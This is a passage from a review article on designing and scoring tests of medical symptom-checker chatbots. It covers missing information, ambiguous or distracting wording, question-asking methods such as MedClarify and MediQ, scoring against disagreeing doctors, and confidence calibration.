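| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
| Imaging | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Examination findings | 7.1 |

A person at home usually has neither laboratory results nor imaging, the two kinds of information that mattered most here.

Symptoms may matter more than the small fall in accuracy after their removal suggests, because Llama still had the test results, which often point to the same disease. At home, there may be nothing to make up for a missing symptom, so accuracy could fall much further. Researchers testing a symptom checker should remove all test results, measure accuracy, and then start removing symptoms.

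The four figures may also come from partly different cases, because many cases in two of the three sets lack some kinds of information. Of the 170 NEJM cases, 82 had laboratory results and 66 had imaging. When a quiz includes a scan, the scan probably determines the answer.

The researchers also hid everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the three sets, fell from 45.7% to 16.6%.

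### The ceiling set by missing facts

Wong and colleagues scored the shortened cases against the original diagnoses. This is the main pitfall in this kind of test, because the original diagnosis may no longer follow from the shortened text.

Suppose 100 people have the same sore throat and fever, 80 from a viral infection and 20 from a bacterial one, and each full vignette includes a throat swab result. Without that result, all 100 vignettes are identical, so the best possible first answer is "viral" every time. Even perfect reasoning would therefore achieve a top-1 accuracy of only 80%.

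Suppose 100 people have the symptoms described in a vignette, 80 with a viral infection and 20 with a bacterial one, and the vignette omits the details that would distinguish them. A chatbot that replies "it could be either, but viral is more likely" gives the best answer the information allows, yet it is marked wrong for the 20 people with a bacterial infection. If the study includes only one of the 100 people, and that person has a bacterial infection, the same reply scores zero.

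For a set of cases with information removed, the ceiling on accuracy is the average probability of the most likely diagnosis, given only the remaining text. This ceiling helps separate accuracy lost to missing information from accuracy lost to poor reasoning. If a chatbot scores 100% with the swab result and 74% without it, and the ceiling without it is 80%, then 20 of the 26 lost points are unavoidable and six reflect poor reasoning.

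Nobody can split the falls in the table above this way, because no doctors answered the shortened cases. Wong and colleagues call the amount of error on incomplete cases "clinically unacceptable", but doctors given only the same facts would also have made many of those errors.

### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is to have doctors who have not seen the full case read the shortened text and list the conditions that are still possible. The researchers then score the chatbot's reply for coverage and precision against this new reference list.

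Top-k scoring doesn't require recruiting more doctors. The maximum expected accuracy is the combined probability of the k most likely diagnoses, so top-2 accuracy can reach 100% in the sore-throat example. However, a chatbot that always ranks the bacterial infection first would also score 100%. Studies should therefore use a k smaller than the number of plausible conditions or report top-1 accuracy as well.

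Because researchers know which fact they removed, they can also give the chatbot credit for asking about it. If it does, they can supply the fact and score its next reply against the original diagnosis, which is a fair standard once the chatbot has the full case.

| Reply to all 100 people | Top-1 | Top-2 | Asks for the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's viral." | 80% | 80% | No |
| "Probably viral, possibly bacterial. Have you had a swab?" | 80% | 100% | Yes |
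| "Have you had a swab?" | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Under top-1 scoring, the overconfident first reply ties with the much better second one. Asking for probabilities would also separate them. One common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A chatbot that gives the viral infection 80% has a gap of 0.2 in 80 cases and 0.8 in 20, so its average score is

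0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

A chatbot that gives it 100% scores 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. Lower is better, so the honest estimate wins.

None of these repairs works if the missing fact can still be inferred from the rest of the case. Deleting "has diabetes" achieves little if the text still mentions insulin. Someone who has not seen the full case should therefore check each shortened version for such clues.

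### Revealing the case in stages

How much a chatbot gains from extra information depends on the disease. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models first listed possible diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examination findings and test results. The table adds up the four models' results.

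| Correct diagnosis first | From the history | After examination and tests |
|---|---|---|
| COPD | 98 of 112 (88%) | 100 of 112 (89%) |
| Relapsing polychondritis | 24 of 112 (21%) | 57 of 112 (51%) |

For COPD, the history was nearly always enough. The extra information helped mainly with the rare disease, where the best model, Doubao, improved from 10 to 22 of 28 cases and Kimi only from 3 to 7. An average over both diseases, which rose from 54% to 70%, would hide the difference between them.

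There is only weak evidence that extra information helps more with rare diseases in general. The difference between the two diseases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and each group contained only one disease. Polychondritis also affects several organs, which may make it hard to recognise from a history regardless of its rarity. Missing information was not the only problem, because when the final diagnosis in a polychondritis case was wrong, the most common error was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result.

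In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when models answer if a case is revealed in stages. They split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and showed 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the question and answer options at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information. In the other, the question came last. When the researchers rejoined the pieces, accuracy was almost the same as on the original text, so splitting the cases had lost little information.

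On the 600 cases from one exam set, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% with the full text and 95.0% when the question came last. When the question came first, only 76.5% of its first answers were right, but its accuracy rose to 94.8% by the end. Across the study, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns.

The experiments by Feng and colleagues ended each case at the first answer, but here the models could revise their answers. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of those 600 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. It therefore often corrected an early mistake, but a user who had already closed the chat would not see the correction.

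Waiting can also leave a case without an answer. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5-mini. Its first answers were more often right (90% against 80%), but it gave no answer in 22% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5-mini.

The kind of information mattered too. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75% of cases when laboratory results appeared at the second of ten turns, but in 14% when they appeared at the fifth. A staged test should therefore vary the order of the facts, or it may measure the effect of one early result.

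### What happened when chatbots could ask

The best-known test of whether models ask for missing information is *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024). It turned multiple-choice exam cases into conversations. The model starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient to learn more. The table shows results for two of the four models on the larger set of cases.

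| Information available | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 84.7% | 55.8% |
| Age, sex and complaint | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| Answer options only | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and complaint, with the option to ask | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| The same, with a confidence check | 60.9% | 50.2% |

The models never asked questions unless they were explicitly given the option. With that option, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower in relative terms than when they answered immediately from the same facts. When GPT-3.5 did ask questions, it often repeated itself or asked for facts that the case did not contain. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to slightly above its score without questions. The answers had therefore been useful, but the model had trouble using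 them in dialogue form.

For the confidence check, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained the rating, repeating this three times. It kept asking questions until the average rating was high enough. Li and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by a relative 22.3% over plain asking and closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between having only the opening complaint and having the full case. Those figures appear to be for GPT-3.5. In the paper's table, Llama 3 70B closed only 9% of its gap.

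Llama scored 46.3% when given no patient information, while guessing among four options would give 25%, so the options themselves must have contained substantial clues to the answers. A test of missing information should use free-text answers, since users at home have no list to choose from.

### How MedClarify chooses its questions

MedClarify is also the name of the system that Wong and colleagues built to ask better questions. It can run on different language models and works in four steps:

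1. The model lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes five candidate questions. Four are meant to separate the top diagnosis from each of the others, and the fifth looks for a condition not yet on the list.
3. For each question, the model imagines a "yes" and a "no" and writes a new list of diagnoses for each. The system then picks the question whose answers are expected to reduce the uncertainty most.
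4. The simulated patient answers, and the system updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each diagnosis's earlier probability by how well it fits the new answer.

The system repeats these steps until it has asked ten questions, one diagnosis exceeds 97%, or the leading diagnosis is more than 85 points ahead of the next.

The third step measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all diagnoses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With p for each diagnosis's probability, it is

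H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that leaves two of them after either answer reduces this to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. The full score is the sum of 0.5 times this gain, 0.35 times a measure of how different the diagnoses after "yes" are from those after "no", and 0.15 times a measure that is higher when several possibilities remain open.

The formula counts "yes" and "no" equally even when one is much less likely, so it can overrate a question whose most informative answer is improbable. Suppose another question confirms one of the four diagnoses if the answer is "yes" and leaves the other three if it is "no". The remaining entropy is 0 bits after "yes" and 1.58 bits after "no", so the formula gives a gain of 2 − 0.79 = 1.21 bits and ranks this question above the one that splits the list in half. But "yes" has only a one-in-four chance. With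 the proper weights, the gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits, which is less than the gain from splitting the list in half.

In one published example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A simpler system, which asked follow-up questions without MedClarify's selection step, asked mostly about his heart, lungs and blood vessels and concluded that he had a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about vomiting and alcohol and correctly identified an inflamed pancreas.

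### What the questions gained

All the results below are for Llama 3.3, averaged over the three sets of cases.

| Information at the start | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | None | 45.7% |
| Demographics and main symptom | None | 16.6% |
| Demographics and main symptom | Plain follow-up questions | 37.8% |
| Demographics and main symptom | Chosen by MedClarify | 43.5% |

MedClarify, which asks questions before answering, gained 26.9 percentage points over answering immediately. Asking questions without its method of choosing them accounted for 21.2 of those points, and the method added the other 5.7. With the newer GPT-5.1, the method added only 2.3 points on one of the exam sets, or about three of 129 cases.

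The simulated patient could also see the whole record, including laboratory and imaging results. In one dialogue, MedClarify asks for the result of a cold agglutinin test, a blood test that few people have heard of. When the NEJM cases were missing only their imaging results, MedClarify improved on an immediate answer by 23.7 points, while plain questions improved on it by about one. Much of MedClarify's advantage probably came from getting the simulated patient to reveal the imaging results. The gain for someone at home, who has no scan to report, is unknown and probably smaller. To measure it, researchers could repeat the test with a simulated patient who knows only what a real one would.

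### What a good reply contains

Suppose researchers delete the mention of a late period from the case of the woman with belly pain. The table shows what a good reply could contain and how to score each part.

| Part of the reply | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "When was your last period, and could you be pregnant?" | Does it ask for the deleted fact, and after how many other questions? |
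| A broader list | Appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy, a twisted ovary, a kidney stone | Coverage and precision against a list based on the shortened text, plus the must-not-miss conditions |
| Conditional advice | "If your period is late or you feel faint, go to the emergency department now. Otherwise, see a doctor today." | Is the urgency right for each possible answer? |

For the conditional advice, doctors need to set one level of urgency for a late period and another for a normal one. They should also set a level for a woman who does not know whether her period is late, because she may be unable to find out before she has to act.

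Researchers should decide in advance whether the test ends with the chatbot's reply. If it does, a reply that only asks a question is not enough, because the patient still does not know what to do tonight. If the conversation continues, such a reply may be a good start, and the researchers can answer the question and score the advice that follows.

When a chatbot asks many questions, researchers can measure the share of the case's facts that it obtains. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) did this for 200 cases with up to 16 turns. Free-form questioning obtained 28.3% of the facts and led to the right diagnosis in 23.5% of cases. REFINE, a method described in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), obtained 46.2% and was right in 38.0%. It checks whether the evidence supports the proposed diagnosis and, if not, has the system ask about the gaps. But this measure gives the late period no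 more weight than a minor detail, and it rewards long interviews that a person in pain may abandon.

Another method is to measure how the questions affect the accuracy of the final diagnosis. *ALFA* (2025) replaced only the part of the MediQ system that writes the questions, so any change in accuracy had to come from them. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, compared the model's own question with a question about a randomly chosen fact that was still hidden. The model Qwen 3.8 reached the right diagnosis in 43.8% of 105 comparisons after its own question and 38.1% after a random one, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.26). It also gave a diagnosis more often after its own question (67.6% of cases, against 57.1%), so its questions may have made it more willing to commit without necessarily giving it useful information.

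### Do chatbots notice that something is missing?

Models are better at detecting that a fact is missing than at identifying which one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems with facts removed and asked how many were missing. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but had trouble identifying the facts they needed. Logic problems state their rules in full, so identifying missing facts may be even harder in medicine.

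A model that can identify missing information when asked may still not ask for it unprompted. The models in the *MediQ* study never asked a question on their own, but they date from 2024 or earlier. In the 2026 triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text replies included a question.

Handler and colleagues found high rates of premature closure for vague but apparently harmless questions, partly because a reply could fail for not seeking clarification even if it gave good conditional advice. The standard prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response. A prompt that told the models to express uncertainty when they lacked information, and to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies, lowered the failure rate across all question types by only four to eight points.

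Other studies remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question to test whether the model declines to choose. Handler and colleagues found that the five models picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of such questions from one exam set, even though they were allowed to abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) report that an explicit option to abstain helped far more than a larger model or more elaborate prompts. These studies show a strong tendency to answer, but a missing option differs from a missing symptom, which a patient can supply if the chatbot asks.

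Yang and Wu tested models under conditions closer to use at home. They showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts about each of 50 computer-generated patients, without saying how much was missing. Each time, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a doctor. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when shown every fact, Qwen asked for more in 25 of the 50 cases, compared with three for Gemini 3.7 Flash and one for GPT-5.6 Terra.

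Qwen was more cautious when it could ask questions or refer patients, but not clearly safer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 right and 32 wrong diagnoses. With the two extra options, it gave 78 right and 30 wrong, as calculated from the published differences. Yang and Wu note that their cases have no reference answer for the best action, so they cannot say how many of the questions and referrals were justified.

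Doctors can supply part of the reference standard by marking whether each version of a case contains enough facts for safe advice. The study should then report how often the chatbot asks for more information when the facts are sufficient and when they are not. Qwen asked in 80% of cases with a quarter of the facts and in 50% with all of them. The 80% figure alone would overstate its ability to notice gaps, because the 50% figure shows that much of its asking had little to do with what was missing.

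## Testing ambiguous and misleading descriptions

A chatbot can also make mistakes when the description is complete. The patient may use a word with several meanings, the symptoms may fit several illnesses, or the message may include irrelevant details. These problems need different tests because they require different replies.

| Problem | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | "I've been dizzy since this morning." The room may be spinning, or the person may feel faint or unsteady. | Ask which it is, and explain when to get help at once |
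| Facts that fit several conditions equally well | A 60-year-old has had an ache behind the breastbone on and off for two days, sometimes after meals and sometimes on the stairs. | Name both acid reflux and heart trouble, and give advice that is safe for either |
| Irrelevant details | A woman with burning pain when she urinates adds that her neighbour has just had a heart attack. | The same as without the neighbour |
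| Contradictory details | A man writes that he has no fever, then that his temperature was 39°C last night. | Point out the conflict and ask about it |

A symptom checker can ask what the patient means by "dizzy", just as it can ask for a fact that was removed from the vignette. Further questions may not identify the cause of the chest pain, because the patient may have nothing more to report and may need an electrocardiogram.

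To test a vague word such as "dizzy", researchers can write a clear version of a case for each meaning of the word and have doctors set the urgency of each version. They then replace the clear wording with "dizzy". The chatbot passes if it asks what the person means or gives advice that is safe for every meaning.

### Counting changed answers

A paraphrase test rewords a case without changing its facts and measures how often the chatbot's answer changes. Accuracy alone can hide these changes. Suppose that after rewording, ten of 100 answers go from right to wrong and seven go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only three percentage points, but 17 patients would get different advice because the wording changed.

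Some answers change even when the message stays the same, so researchers should also send the original text twice. If 17 of 100 answers change after a rewording and six change between identical messages, the wording probably accounts for about 11 of the 17 changes. In the psychiatric triage study, Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message two more times and found an agreement of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. If a chatbot is that consistent, nearly all the changes after a rewording would come from the wording.

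### Tone, gender and spelling

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, used a language model to reword cancer patients' questions and Reddit posts. They told the model to use words such as "kind of" and "maybe" in an "uncertain" version, and exclamations and words such as "really" in a "colorful" one. Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should be seen in person, and needed tests or a referral.

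The researchers conclude that gender and style affected the models more than the students, but their measure makes this hard to judge. They used mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the reworded version. A model that answers "no" every time scores zero, the worst possible value, even though rewording never changes its answer. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, which may partly explain their low scores.

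In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five models and measured accuracy instead. The reference answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original text. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians' score may be inflated, because a physician whose vote helps set the reference will usually agree with it.

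Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B never lost more than 3.6 points, but it had the lowest starting accuracy. The researchers changed the tone in only two of their four datasets. If the original score covers all four, part of the drop comes from the difference in cases.

A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing each reworded case with its own original. It also leaves out cases where the physicians' majority answer changed, since the rewording may have altered the facts. All five models, which are old by now, lost points on average across the changes of tone and gender: GPT-4o lost 3.6, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, MedGemma 1.3, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but they were bound to look stable because the analysis kept only cases where their majority answer stayed the same. The losses of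 Qwen and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss, while GPT-4o's is modest.

Hedging can also change the clinical evidence in a vignette. "I think I maybe passed out" is weaker evidence of a blackout than "I passed out", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently. Researchers who want to test tone alone should leave the key symptoms unhedged.

Neither study tested spelling errors. According to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), language models handle typing errors better than earlier software but still need careful prompts. A spelling test could drop or replace one letter in every twentieth word. One version would leave numbers, drug names and medical terms unchanged, and a second would allow errors in them too. The two versions need separate scores because one wrong letter in a medical term can change the symptom, for example from "dysphagia" (trouble swallowing) to "dysphasia"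 (trouble with language).

### The same vignettes in English and French

Translation changes the wording more drastically. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues wrote 180 vignettes in French, and two physicians translated them into English. Five models answered each vignette once in each language. The same two physicians marked every reply out of 18, with up to three points for the diagnosis and the rest for the reasoning.

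| | English lead, out of 18 | Full marks for diagnosis, English | Full marks for diagnosis, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.08 | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.91 | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 | 26.4% | 20.6% |

Every model except o3 scored significantly higher in English overall, but only by 2% to 5% of the scale. On the diagnosis mark, only Llama's difference was statistically significant. The lack of a significant overall difference for o3 is weak evidence that it handles both languages equally well, because its median score was 18 out of 18 in both, which left little room for a difference.

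Much of the overall gap between English and French came from the reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo earned the point for its differential diagnosis in 78.1% of English ratings and 65.0% of French ones. However, the two physicians barely agreed on when to award that point (κ = 0.12), and they could see which language they were marking.

The prompt's instructions stayed in English for both versions, but a French patient would write everything in French, so the study doesn't quite measure what French users get. It also covers only one widely used European language, and Bazoge and colleagues expect larger gaps for languages with less training text.

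### Adding an irrelevant sentence

In a distractor test, researchers add a sentence that should not affect the answer and measure how much accuracy falls. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams for such a test in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They took a medical term from a wrong option and had GPT-4o write a distractor sentence containing it. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." Others applied it to someone other than the patient.

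One question describes a drowsy man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol. The added sentence mentions that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of her low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated the candy as a clue and diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. The average drop was just under 4% for commercial models and almost 11% for general-purpose open models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

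*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder. For each question, a language model wrote 24 candidate sentences of each kind, eight for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly pushed that model towards a wrong answer.

| Accuracy | No added sentence | Sentence from the 2025 test | Hardest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
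| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

All nine open models in the study lost between 19 and 32 points, which shows how badly a well-chosen sentence can mislead a model. The study tried 24 remarks and used the worst, so its results do not show how often patients' stray remarks mislead models.

Hong and colleagues also added sentences that pointed to the correct option. Across four models, average accuracy was 78.5% with these sentences and 40.8% with sentences that pointed to a wrong option. When the researchers blocked the models' access to the added sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases, so the models were using the sentence as a clue whether it was right or wrong.

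Switching off the parts of the models that earlier research had linked to distraction raised accuracy to 58.8% on the misleading sentences but cut it to 32.9% on the helpful ones. The models avoided whichever option the sentence suggested, without getting any better at judging whether the sentence was relevant. A test with only misleading sentences would have made this look like a success.

Hong and colleagues propose a method that finds the sentence with the most influence on a model's answer and blocks it only if it fits poorly with the rest of the case. The method raised the accuracy of three models by 17 to 23 points on the hardest sentences and lowered it by about two points on normal questions. It requires access to a model's internal workings, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

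Multiple choice probably exaggerates the problem for symptom checkers, since the added sentence points to one of the listed answers. A better test would ask for a free-text diagnosis and include a control version with a neutral sentence of the same length, to separate the effect of the medical term from that of extra text. It would also have doctors confirm that the added sentence is irrelevant, because a seemingly irrelevant remark such as "My husband has a headache too" can be a clue to carbon monoxide poisoning.

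### Contradictory and false details

When details in a vignette conflict, its original answer may no longer be right. Researchers can insert a single contradiction, such as a temperature of 39°C in a vignette that says the patient has no fever, and record whether the reply mentions it and whether the advice is safe whichever statement is true. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) is a benchmark for contradictory evidence, but it describes patients by 448 structured features, unlike the way people describe their symptoms.

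It is hard to show that a false detail caused a wrong diagnosis. *MedDialBench* (2026) tests models on simulated patients who behave in unhelpful ways. Its two model judges agreed well on whether a diagnosis was correct (κ = 0.88), but much less on whether false information had caused an error (κ = 0.47). Comparing results from the same case with and without the false detail is more reliable.

*MedDialBench* also provides a way to test whether two problems together do more harm than expected:

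ratio = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with A × accuracy with B).

Suppose a chatbot scores 80% on clear cases, 72% when the wording is vague and 60% when a detail is false. If the two effects are independent, it should score 0.72 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 54% when a case has both problems. If it scores 45%, the ratio of observed to expected score is 0.83, and the combination lowers the score more than expected from the separate results.

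### Scoring against doctors who disagree

Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, are designed for cases on which experts disagree. Test-takers read a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new fact, then judge how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. A panel of experts answers the same questions beforehand. The panel's most common answer earns one point, and any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one.

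In an invented test item, a woman has pain in her lower right belly, and the proposed diagnosis is appendicitis. The item then adds a positive pregnancy test, which makes ectopic pregnancy a strong alternative.

| Appendicitis is now | Experts, out of 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Less likely | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| More likely | 0 | 0 |
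| Much more likely | 0 | 0 |

The experts themselves would average (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10 = 77% on this item, so 100% is the wrong benchmark. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) found average scores of 76.7 for specialists, 71.2 for doctors in specialist training and 51.6 for medical students.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such questions to ten language models. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The older reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The best models matched or beat medical students on several exams, but not senior trainees or specialists.

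The models chose the extreme answers too often and "unchanged" too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, which fits the distractor results. The question format may add to the problem, because asking how a fact changes a diagnosis suggests that it does.

Education News Canada (2025) reports that some recent improvements in AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. The scores only partly support the idea that reasoning models do worse on these tests. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o beat o1-preview, but the later reasoning model o3 beat both.

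A low score can also come from how a model uses the scale. In the example, "much less likely" earns half as much as "less likely", though both would prompt a doctor to look for an ectopic pregnancy. Researchers could therefore add a second score that counts only the direction of each answer. With the two "less likely" answers merged, nine experts agree and either answer earns the full point. If a model's score then rises to the specialists' level, its answers correctly reflect whether the facts make a diagnosis more or less likely but overstate how much.

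*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the public questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks for newer models such as GPT-5.2. Its overall ranking combines many kinds of task, so a high rank does not show that a model handles new facts well.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A chatbot that can't be sure of the answer can still be useful if it conveys how unsure it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where it claims to be 80% sure. The Brier score is the squared-gap score from the sore-throat example, averaged over N cases (a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0):

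Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − result)².

In this invented example, three chatbots give the same four answers with different confidence. Three of the answers are right.

| Case | Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95%, gap² 0.0025 | 75%, gap² 0.0625 | 90%, gap² 0.01 |
| 2 | Right | 95%, gap² 0.0025 | 75%, gap² 0.0625 | 80%, gap² 0.04 |
| 3 | Wrong | 95%, gap² 0.9025 | 75%, gap² 0.5625 | 40%, gap² 0.16 |
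| 4 | Right | 95%, gap² 0.0025 | 75%, gap² 0.0625 | 70%, gap² 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A lower Brier score is better. Chatbot A is overconfident. Chatbot B is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its 75% accuracy, but it was no less confident about case 3, which it got wrong. Chatbot C has the best score because it was least sure of the answer it got wrong. A study should therefore report the average confidence for right and wrong answers as well as the Brier score.

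In the psychiatric triage study, 95.6% of the 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots chose the wrong level of urgency in 786 replies, but only about 80 replies had a lower confidence rating or none. At least 44% of the "high" ratings must therefore have accompanied a wrong answer, usually one that was too urgent.

In the explanations for the missed emergencies, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly. The chatbots still advised waiting a day or two because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. A user could not have identified these replies from the confidence the chatbots stated. Future studies should ask for confidence as a percentage, because a rating such as "high" has no fixed value and cannot be used to calculate a Brier score.

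How often a model declines to choose a wrong answer also depends on how that option is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from published clinical cases, leaving three wrong ones and an option to choose none of them. GPT-5.2 chose this last option in just over 50% of cases when it was worded "None of the Above", but in only 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". A model's low rate of choosing "I don't know" may therefore reflect the wording as well as overconfidence.

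### One right answer or a range

One reason to accept only a single right answer is that the patient has to choose one course of action. Accepting a range of answers can also hide poor judgement. With four levels of urgency, random guessing scores 25% if one level is accepted and 50% if two are. A chatbot that always picks the less urgent of two accepted levels also gets the same score as one that always picks the more urgent, as could happen in the borderline cases of the ChatGPT Health study.

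The argument for accepting a range of answers is that doctors often disagree about the same text. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each. Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63.1% of the time. The researchers called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its ratings agreed. They called it an edge case if all its ratings, or all but one, fell on two neighbouring levels, and they accepted either level as correct. This gave 62 clear vignettes, 48 edge cases and two that were neither. If only one level counted as correct, a chatbot could fail an edge case by giving the same advice as nearly half the clinicians.

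Disagreement among clinicians does not explain all the errors, though. The chatbots chose the right level in only 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also agreed less often on that level, but the chatbots still did worst there when the researchers looked only at clear vignettes. The chatbots also did slightly worse on emergencies when judged by the clinicians' ratings, under-triaging 8.1% of the cases that at least 75% of clinicians considered emergencies, compared with 5.5% under the original answers. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot and paid for the ratings.

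*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with an expert panel on difficult breast cancer decisions. The models' first choice matched the panel's in 54% to 64% of questions. Counting a second choice raised agreement to between 77% and 89%, although that range excludes yes-or-no questions. The study tested treatment decisions rather than triage, but it shows how much a more lenient scoring rule can change a score.

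Scoring against the full spread of doctors' answers keeps more information than either rule. If six of ten doctors say "see a doctor today" and four say "go to the emergency department", the script concordance rule gives 1 point for the first answer and 0.67 for the second. The most popular answer is not always the safest, so researchers still need to flag any advice that would be dangerous if the minority were right.

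Tests should not reward a chatbot for reproducing the doctors' split across repeated runs. A chatbot that sends four of ten identical patients to hospital and tells the other six to see a doctor matches the split, but each patient's advice depends on luck. Two people in the Oxford study of lay users got opposite advice after sending similar messages. A chatbot should give all ten patients the same advice and explain that doctors might disagree.

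Researchers should choose the scoring rule based on how they built the case. Adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so accepting only one answer is fair if the original case had one. If the facts fit several conditions equally well, doctors should rate the exact text the chatbot will see, and their answers should set the range of acceptable answers. Reporting the score under both rules shows how many of the chatbot's answers count as errors only because the researchers accepted a single answer.

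## When laypeople or simulated patients describe the case

In most of the tests described so far, a doctor or researcher selected and organized the facts before giving them to the chatbot. Patients at home have to do this themselves, without knowing which symptoms matter. In a clinic, the doctor asks questions to get these facts, and the answers often settle the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

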